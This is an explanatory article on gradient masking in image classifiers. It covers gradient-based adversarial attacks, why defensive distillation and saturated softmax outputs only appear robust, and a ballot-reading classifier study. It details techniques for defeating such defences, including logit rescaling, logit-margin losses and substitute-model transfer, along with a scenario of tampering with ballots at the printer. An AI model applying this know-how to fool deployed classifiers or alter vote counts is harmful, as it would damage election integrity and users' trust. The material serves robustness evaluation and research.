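# Gradient Masking and Obfuscated Gradients: Why Some Defences Against Adversarial Examples Only Appear to Work

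## How gradient attacks work and how a defence can hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes a machine-learning model look more secure than it is. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient, which shows which small changes to a picture push the model towards a mistake. When a defence leaves that gradient zero, wrong or random, the attack fails and the defence appears to work. The pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by another method. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers had quickly refuted most published defences, and they gave gradient masking as a typical reason why a standard attack fails against a new one. The problem still occurs, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained to read voting ballots.

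An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

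Training relies on a loss, a number that gets larger as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. To train a model, an engineer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to the picture. This input gradient has one entry for each colour value in the picture. The entry's sign shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss would change.

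### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled the result a gibbon.

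Researchers state the limit using a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Some papers write 8/256, which makes no practical difference. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Under a smaller ℓ2 budget, the attacker cannot change every value by that much and has to choose which ones to change most.

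Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is highly limited and that a model robust within it may still fail in more realistic ones. They argue that it is still useful because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail elsewhere.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.031, n = 3,072 and every weight of size 0.1, the total grows by about 9.5. Random noise of the same size on every value looks just as faint to a person, but it typically shifts the total by only about 0.17 because most of the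 contributions cancel. The attacker gets the larger shift by using the input gradient to find the right sign for each value.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, turns this reasoning into a one-line attack on a picture x with correct label y and a model with weights θ:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the input gradient ∇ₓL once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear model, this is the most damaging change that the ℓ∞ budget allows. One such model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. For a deep network the method is an approximation,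 because it treats the loss as linear across the whole permitted region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point xᵗ and moves every value by a small amount α, for instance 2/255. The projection Π then brings the picture back inside the budget. In the ℓ∞ norm, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε, setting it to the nearest edge of the permitted range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent in their attacks, as needed. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the run from several such points.

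To test PGD, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. The evidence is good for the networks they studied, but it does not carry over to a model with masked gradients. If the gradient is zero everywhere, no run leaves its starting point, and the final losses may cluster just as tightly around a low value.

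### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker does not know the weights. This attacker either works from the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the top label, or uses another model to build the attack.

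Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not vice versa, because an attacker who has the weights can still use any black-box method.

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another. It often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* that an attacker needs only labels from the target. They sent a small set of images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then made new images by shifting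 the existing ones in directions that changed the substitute's output, asked for labels again, and repeated the cycle. When they ran a gradient attack on the substitute, whose weights they knew, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. The attack never used the target's gradient, so hiding that gradient would not have directly prevented it.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

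Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within the budget. A defender wants to know how the model does against the worst permitted change to each picture, but computing that exactly is usually intractable. An attack tries only a tiny part of the permitted region. Any mistake it finds is real, but when it finds none, the picture counts as correctly classified whether no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of pictures that no attack within the budget can break.

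Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the gap into a formula. Let L be the model's average loss under the worst permitted change to each input, and let L̂(f) be its average loss under the changes that a particular attack f finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = L − L̂(f)

Accuracy measured under an attack cannot be lower than accuracy under the worst permitted change, because no attack does more damage than that change. A weak attack can therefore only make a defence look better than it is. Ordinary test error, by contrast, can come out too high or too low, and the errors even out over many samples. In one test, a denoising network was meant to remove perturbations of up to 2/255 from photographs before classification. Its accuracy was 75% under the kind of attack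 its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one.

The upper bound on a model's robust accuracy can drop more than once. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a public leaderboard of defences, describes a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks now commonly used to evaluate defences, lowered the figure to 18.50%. One attack in the suite is a random search that uses no gradients, and running it with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the figure again, to 7.40%. All three numbers are valid upper bounds, and another attack might produce a lower one. For some defences, however, the figure barely changes. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, a CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.81% scored 52.84% against the suite.

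A failed transfer attack also doesn't prove that a model is robust. Uesato and colleagues point out that the success of these attacks depends on how closely the source model resembles the target, and they found a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) concludes that a researcher may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients at all, since the right attack may not have been found yet.

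### A one-dimensional example

A model with a single input is enough to show how masking works. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the classifier return the probability of "cat" as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

so that it labels anything above 0.5 a cat and anything else a dog. Take a dog at x = 0.48 and a budget of 0.031. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.45, so its answer is correct, though only just. The loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope at this point is 10p, or 4.5. Because the slope is positive, FGSM adds the whole budget and arrives at 0.511, where the probability of "cat" is 0.53. The attack has worked.

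Now the defender changes the model to output exactly 1 above 0.5 and exactly 0 everywhere else. The derivative is zero at every point except the threshold, where it does not exist. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns 0.48 unchanged, and PGD from the same starting point never moves. But the threshold is still 0.5, and the model still labels everything between 0.5 and 0.511 a cat. Suppose all the dogs in the test set lie between 0.47 and 0.5. True robust accuracy on them is 0% for both versions of the model, but the accuracy measured with FGSM is 0% for the first version and 100% for the second.

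Other attacks succeed easily. The attacker can run FGSM on the old smooth curve, or on a substitute trained from the new model's labels, and submit 0.511. The attacker can also estimate the slope by comparing outputs at two well-separated inputs. The new model returns 0 at 0.45 and 1 at 0.51, which gives an average slope of about 17 and the right direction to push. Uesato and colleagues attack full-sized classifiers in a similar way, estimating slopes from finite changes in random directions. Random guessing also has a fair chance here, since about 18% of the points within the budget lie past the threshold. With 3,072 inputs, random guesses rarely succeed, as the cancelling noise in the linear model suggests.

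*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the substitute attack with a similar one-dimensional drawing. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) makes the argument with an image classifier. In one mode, the classifier returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", and a tiny change to the picture shifts those figures slightly. In another, it returns only "airplane", and the tiny change has no visible effect on the output. The second mode gives the attacker less information, but the model still classifies every picture as it did in the first.

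Deployed systems also contain steps of this kind. Engineers quantise networks, storing their numbers at low precision, so that the networks can run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that the rounding has a zero derivative almost everywhere and gives a false sense of security, because attackers can compute adversarial examples on a smooth full-precision model and transfer them to the quantised one.

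### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot and colleagues, who used it for a category of defences that their substitute attack evaded. Later papers quote a definition in which the model "does not have useful gradients" for finding adversarial examples. This definition covers both deliberate and accidental masking. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reports that two leading defences of the time masked gradients by accident. These were defensive distillation, which can push softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost disappears, and adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

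Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for a narrower case, in which the construction of the defence necessarily causes the masking. They contrast it with masking that a model acquires in training, when its weights settle into a state where the gradient points the wrong way. Their three types are:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable.
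- Stochastic gradients change from one query to the next because the defence randomises the input or the network, so a single sample gives a poor estimate of the true gradient.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control because the defence feeds its output back in as input many times, which amounts to an extremely deep network.

For each type they also built a countermeasure: a smooth stand-in for the step that breaks the gradient (BPDA), an average over many random draws (EOT), and a change of variables that avoids differentiating through the long computation. They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, within the perturbation limits the designers had set.

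## Defensive distillation: gradients that vanish in a saturated softmax

Defensive distillation retrains an image classifier to resist adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little loss of accuracy on unmodified images. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the attack had failed for superficial reasons. After a small repair, it succeeded on 96.4% of images.

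### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gave, so that it could run on devices such as phones. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size, because they wanted robustness rather than compression. Their method relies on a temperature T, a number that divides the logits before they enter the softmax:

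pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is its probability. Ordinary classifiers use a temperature of T = 1. For a given set of logits, a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the class with the largest logit.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
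2. Run the teacher on every training picture at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new pictures.

A soft label contains more information than the name of a class. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", which tells the second network that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this to discourage overconfidence and to make the network's output change more smoothly around each training picture. They supported the idea with a derivative, which gives the effect of an input value x on the probability of class i:

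∂pᵢ/∂x = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σⱼ pⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes the derivative smaller, but T goes back to 1 when the network is in use. Papernot and colleagues' intuition was that the reduced sensitivity would remain in the weights, and they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

Their measurements seemed to support the intuition. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradient's average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test pictures, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But they used 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of these gradients may have been exactly zero. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks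 were close to optimal for any model and it was not clear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### Why the gradient disappears

The derivative is correct, but the logits do not stay fixed. The training loss depends on them only through z/T, so a network trained at T = 100 needs logits 100 times larger to reach the same loss as an ordinary network. Training increases the logits until the correct class's probability is close to 1.

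Suppose a two-class classifier gives a picture the logits 6 and 0. The softmax then gives the first class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.9975. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that class with respect to the first logit is p − 1, or about −0.0025. That is small, but a computer can represent it easily.

The same classifier trained at T = 100 needs logits of 600 and 0 to reach the same loss on this picture. In use, the temperature is 1, so the logits are no longer divided by 100 and the second class gets a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²⁶⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the first class's probability becomes exactly 1 and the gradient at the logits exactly 0. Backpropagation multiplies every earlier derivative by that zero, which makes the input gradient zero too. This stops FGSM, which would still work if the gradient were tiny but nonzero.

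An attacker who divides the logits by 100 gets back 6 and 0, and recovers the gradient of 0.0025 with respect to the rescaled logit. The gradient with respect to the original logit is 100 times smaller, but that logit changes 100 times as fast when the picture changes, so the input gradient matches the ordinary network's. Scaling preserves the order of the logits (600 is larger than 0, just as 6 is), so the classifier's decision stays the same, and any change to the picture that reverses the order of the ordinary network's logits also reverses the order of the scaled ones.

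In this state, which researchers call saturation, the output is so close to its limit that changing the input barely moves it. The one-dimensional cat-and-dog classifier lost its gradient in the same way when a step replaced its smooth curve. Distillation makes the curve so steep that 32-bit arithmetic rounds most of it to the same values as a step. Similar rounding occurs in the undefended ballot-reading classifiers.

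Carlini and Wagner checked the explanation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They rebuilt the defence at T = 100, the hardest to attack of the settings its designers had proposed. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, a factor of about 83, close to the predicted 100. In the distilled network, this sum varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 457, so the gradient need not vanish on all of them.

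### Repairing the pixel-selection attack

Papernot and colleagues had tested their defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker picks a target class and, for each pair of pixels, computes α, which measures how much raising both pixels would raise the target class's output, and β, which measures the combined effect on all the other classes. Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, the attacker chooses the one with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to their extreme value. The attacker repeats this until the network outputs the target class or more than 112 pixels have changed, about 14% of an MNIST image.

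An attacker can compute α and β from either the probabilities or the logits. The original description of JSMA uses logits, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used probabilities against distilled networks. With probabilities, the attack fails because saturation makes every derivative zero, so α and β are also zero and no pair of pixels qualifies.

When the attack uses logits, the derivatives don't vanish, but it still fails because it gives every logit equal weight, even those of very unlikely classes. Raising the least likely class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, yet the change still counts towards β. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack skips that pixel. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. This can only be part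 of the explanation, because multiplying every logit by exactly 100 would scale α and β equally and leave the choice of pixels unchanged. The distilled network's logits must also differ in some other way.

Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack avoids both problems. It computes the derivatives from the probabilities, which gives unlikely classes little weight, and divides the logits by T first, which prevents saturation. It also replaces the product of α and β with the difference α − β and selects one pixel at a time instead of two. The original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time at T = 100, while the repaired one succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the picture.

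On an ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. The ten-point gap in success rates is therefore poor evidence that distillation weakens a network, but their conclusion that it makes a network no more secure does not depend on that gap.

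### The logit-margin loss

Dividing by T works only for a defence that has a temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a more general attack by leaving the softmax out of the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, c is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms, and f is the logit-margin loss for a target class t:

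f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the logit for class i. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, or zero if none does. In the two-class example, if the second class is the target, f is 600 for the distilled network and 6 for the ordinary one. In both cases its derivative is 1 with respect to the first logit and −1 with respect to the second. The formula has no exponential, so large logits cannot make the gradient round to zero.

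Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate objectives on ordinary networks. Cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, performed worst. Its gradient averaged about one millionth at the original picture but about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the attack produced a bigger change than necessary. Saturation already weakened cross-entropy attacks on undefended networks, and distillation made it severe enough to stop them from starting.

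The new attacks reached their target class 100% of the time against networks distilled at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That rate alone is weak evidence, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image. The size of the change is more informative, so the table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with the last two rows on a 0–1 scale.

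| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to one value (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%, but the distilled network's average ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is still below the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

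They also repeated the original temperature experiment, training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new ℓ2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so higher temperatures made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

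The parameter κ also made a transfer attack possible. When κ is above zero, the attacker keeps going until the target class leads by κ, which produces adversarial examples that the source network misclassifies with high confidence. Nearly all of these examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks once κ reached about 20, and all of them transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one at κ = 40.

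### FGSM and an unexplained failure

In July 2016, the defence's proponents Papernot and McDaniel published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), which tested it against FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test digits with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100. The distilled network ran at temperature 1, so saturation could have blocked FGSM just as it had blocked JSMA. The defence had now withstood a second attack, but because both attacks relied on the softmax gradient, the result could not show whether adversarial examples still existed.

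Saturation may not fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner wrote that FGSM still fails when the attacker divides the logits by T, and that they could not explain why. They cited a paper by Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but that paper doesn't mention rescaling the logits. FGSM is also weak at reaching a chosen class. On Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network, it reached a random target only 42% of the time, even though they let ε grow as large as needed.

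Adversarial examples still existed for distilled networks. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a later version of the paper on the MetaMind attack, distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but images made by running it on a substitute trained from the distilled network's labels fooled the distilled network at every temperature. They saw a similar pattern in some adversarially trained models. They hypothesised that distillation shrinks the gradient close to the training images, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradient that FGSM needs. Two of the paper's authors, Papernot and McDaniel, had helped design defensive distillation.

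### The 2017 revision and what became of it

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method. They attributed the success of Carlini and Wagner's attacks to gradient masking and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

The new version gets its soft labels from a different source. The defender runs the first network 20 times on each training picture with dropout switched on, which removes a random selection of neurons on each run. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about that picture. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and this new one:

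- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ

Here σ(x) is the variance of the logits for picture x, σₘₐₓ is the largest variance in the training set, and α is a weight that Papernot and McDaniel set to 0.9 (unrelated to the α in JSMA). A picture with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The second network is meant to label unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial ones, as outliers. Another term in the training loss acts on the gap between logits to counter the small perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's method finds.

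On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits as outliers. It gave the right class or the outlier label to a large fraction of the adversarial examples from JSMA and from a one-step gradient attack at ℓ2 distances below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded with κ between 2 and 2.5. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask its gradients. This is better evidence than they had for the original, since a model that masks its gradients usually does much worse against transfer attacks than against direct ones. But all three attacks were older than the revision, and Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

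No independent test of the revised method seems to have been published, so its robustness to an attack designed against it is unknown. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes it in one sentence as a fix for numerical instabilities. The original method still appears in recent papers. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) distils a network at T = 100 "to improve robustness" before using it as a test target for optimisation methods that need no gradients. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work as showing that distillation is insufficient without other defences, which is a generous reading because distillation added almost no robustness in those experiments.

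The effect reappeared in a simpler form when Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ordinary classifiers at high temperatures and tested them at temperature 1, with no teacher or soft labels. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a network trained at temperature 1 had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD, while one trained at temperature 100 had 94.29%, close to its clean accuracy of 95.05%. They described this as a surprising benefit of high temperatures.

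They also ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD was stronger on the ordinary network, where it left 0% accuracy and the other attack left 19.19%. On the high-temperature network, the Carlini and Wagner variant was stronger, leaving 37.32% accuracy compared with 94.29% for PGD. Saturation would produce this pattern, because it disables an attack on the cross-entropy loss but not one on the logit margin.

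Xuan and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that a high temperature places each picture at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction to follow. They accept that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks. They write that the attacker's gradients "are not attenuated" because the temperature is 1 during the attack. In Carlini and Wagner's analysis, however, the gradient vanishes because the temperature returns to 1 after training at 100. Running PGD on the logits divided by 100 would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xuan and colleagues ran all their attacks at temperature 1.

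## Ballot-reading classifiers: zero gradients that nobody designed

Defensive distillation made a network's logits so large that the softmax gradient vanished. On an easy enough task, ordinary training can have the same effect. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a team based mainly at the University of Connecticut trained six classifiers, without any added defence, to tell blank ballot bubbles from filled ones. One classifier's measured robust accuracy was still 100% when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount. The true figure is 0%, because such an attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one.

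### The task, the models and the attacker

Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, which a machine called a tabulator scans and counts. Each classifier in the study takes a greyscale picture of one bubble, 40 × 50 pixels in size, and labels it as marked or blank. The team trained each model twice. The first training set had 42,679 pictures of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. The second added 423,703 "swatches", artificial smudges close to the border of what an optical scanner counts as a mark. Voters also leave ticks, crosses and stray pen marks, and the models trained only on clear bubbles handled borderline pictures badly.

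The simplest model was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters. SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network, had about 29,000. Two standard convolutional networks were larger, ResNet-20 with about 570,000 parameters and VGG-16 with about 14.7 million. The vision transformers CaiT and Twins had about 56 million each. On clear bubbles, every model except one version of the SVM was at least 99.9% accurate.

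The imagined attacker breaks into a company that prints ballots and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the tabulator reads them as votes. White-box access is realistic because, under voluntary federal guidelines, manufacturers should publish how their machines classify marks. As far as the team knows, no real tabulator uses these six models. For each model, the team attacked 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles that the model had classified correctly, with ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 255/255. The main attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

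### From full confidence to a zero gradient

Cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the model becomes more confident, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches it. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger. Clear bubbles are so easy to classify that ResNet-20 assigned them probabilities of exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1].

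For a filled bubble, the gradient at the logits is then [1, 0] − [1, 0], which is zero, so the attack stops, as it did on distilled networks.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the winning probability rounds to 1 once the logits are about 17 apart. The gradient is still nonzero at that point because the losing class has a tiny positive probability, and that is enough for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs. The losing probability rounds to zero once the gap passes about 103, where it falls below the 32-bit limit of about 10⁻⁴⁵. In some software this happens at a gap of about 87, because the software saves time by treating anything below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ as zero.

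The team traced the arithmetic for two similar-looking swatches in ResNet-20. The first had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the losing class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and left a usable gradient. The second had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gave the losing class a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, and its gradient was zero. The team says this probability was too small for the 32-bit format, but the format can just hold it. Either the software must have set it to zero, or later multiplications must have made it too small to hold.

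They also suspect TensorFloat-32, a faster number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA chips. It stores fewer digits than the standard 32-bit format but covers the same range of exponents, so it makes the logits less precise without making small numbers round to zero much sooner. The team found that zero gradients occur without it. They did not try 64-bit numbers, which would keep the losing probability above zero up to a logit gap of about 744.

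The size of the logits depends on how the network is trained. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports that near-zero losses inflated a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the inflation fell to 4.48 points. The ballot team trained SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 without weight decay. Some of the same researchers later retrained ResNet-20 with a little weight decay on a new set of ballot images. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cross-entropy attack then reduced its accuracy to 0% at the full budget. The new data and a change of optimiser may also have contributed to this result.

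### How often the gradient was zero

To count the zero gradients, the team ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.031 on three of the models. The table shows how many of the 500 pictures in each group had an input gradient of exactly zero at the first step.

| Model | Training pictures | Filled bubbles | Blank bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | either set | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | clear bubbles only | 500 | 0 |
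| SimpleCNN | bubbles and swatches | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | clear bubbles only | 500 | 500 |
| ResNet-20 | bubbles and swatches | 23 | 156 |

SimpleCNN's two columns differ because of the probability it gave the losing class. When the model was trained on clear bubbles, that probability averaged about 10⁻²¹ for blank bubbles, which is enough for an attack, and 0 for filled ones.

VGG-16 was not part of this count, but its results were just as odd. After training on bubbles and swatches, its robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 0% at a budget of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The larger budget allows every picture that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. At 255/255, the attack failed to find adversarial examples that it had found at 64/255.

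ResNet-20 trained on the same pictures behaved similarly, rising from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. One possible cause is that APGD normally starts with a step of twice the budget. A large first step may land on a picture that the network also classifies correctly with full confidence, where the gradient is again zero. Ordinary PGD left this network at 16.6% at every budget, close to the 17.9% of pictures that started with a zero gradient.

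FGSM should leave a picture with a zero gradient unchanged. Yet all 1,000 clear bubbles had zero gradients in the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, and FGSM still reduced that network's accuracy to 0% at the full budget. The study does not explain this discrepancy, but the FGSM code may have computed the gradient differently.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Cross-entropy attacks fail here because their gradient depends on the scale of the logits. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced for one of AutoAttack's components, removes this dependence on scale:

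DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't, so the attacker tries to increase the loss.

Suppose the logits are 6, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct. The loss is −(6 − 2)/(6 − 0), or about −0.67. Adding 50 to every logit gives −(56 − 52)/(56 − 50), which is the same because the 50 cancels in each subtraction. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −400/600, which is also the same because the 100 cancels in the division.

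With two classes there is no third-largest logit. If the second-largest were used instead, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified picture, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient zero.

The ballot team simply dropped the denominator:

L(x, y) = −(z_y − z_other)

This is Carlini and Wagner's logit margin in untargeted form, without the confidence setting κ, so large logits cannot make its gradient round to zero. Adding the same constant to every logit still has no effect, but because the loss is no longer a ratio, multiplying the logits by 100 makes it 100 times larger. That rarely matters for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs.

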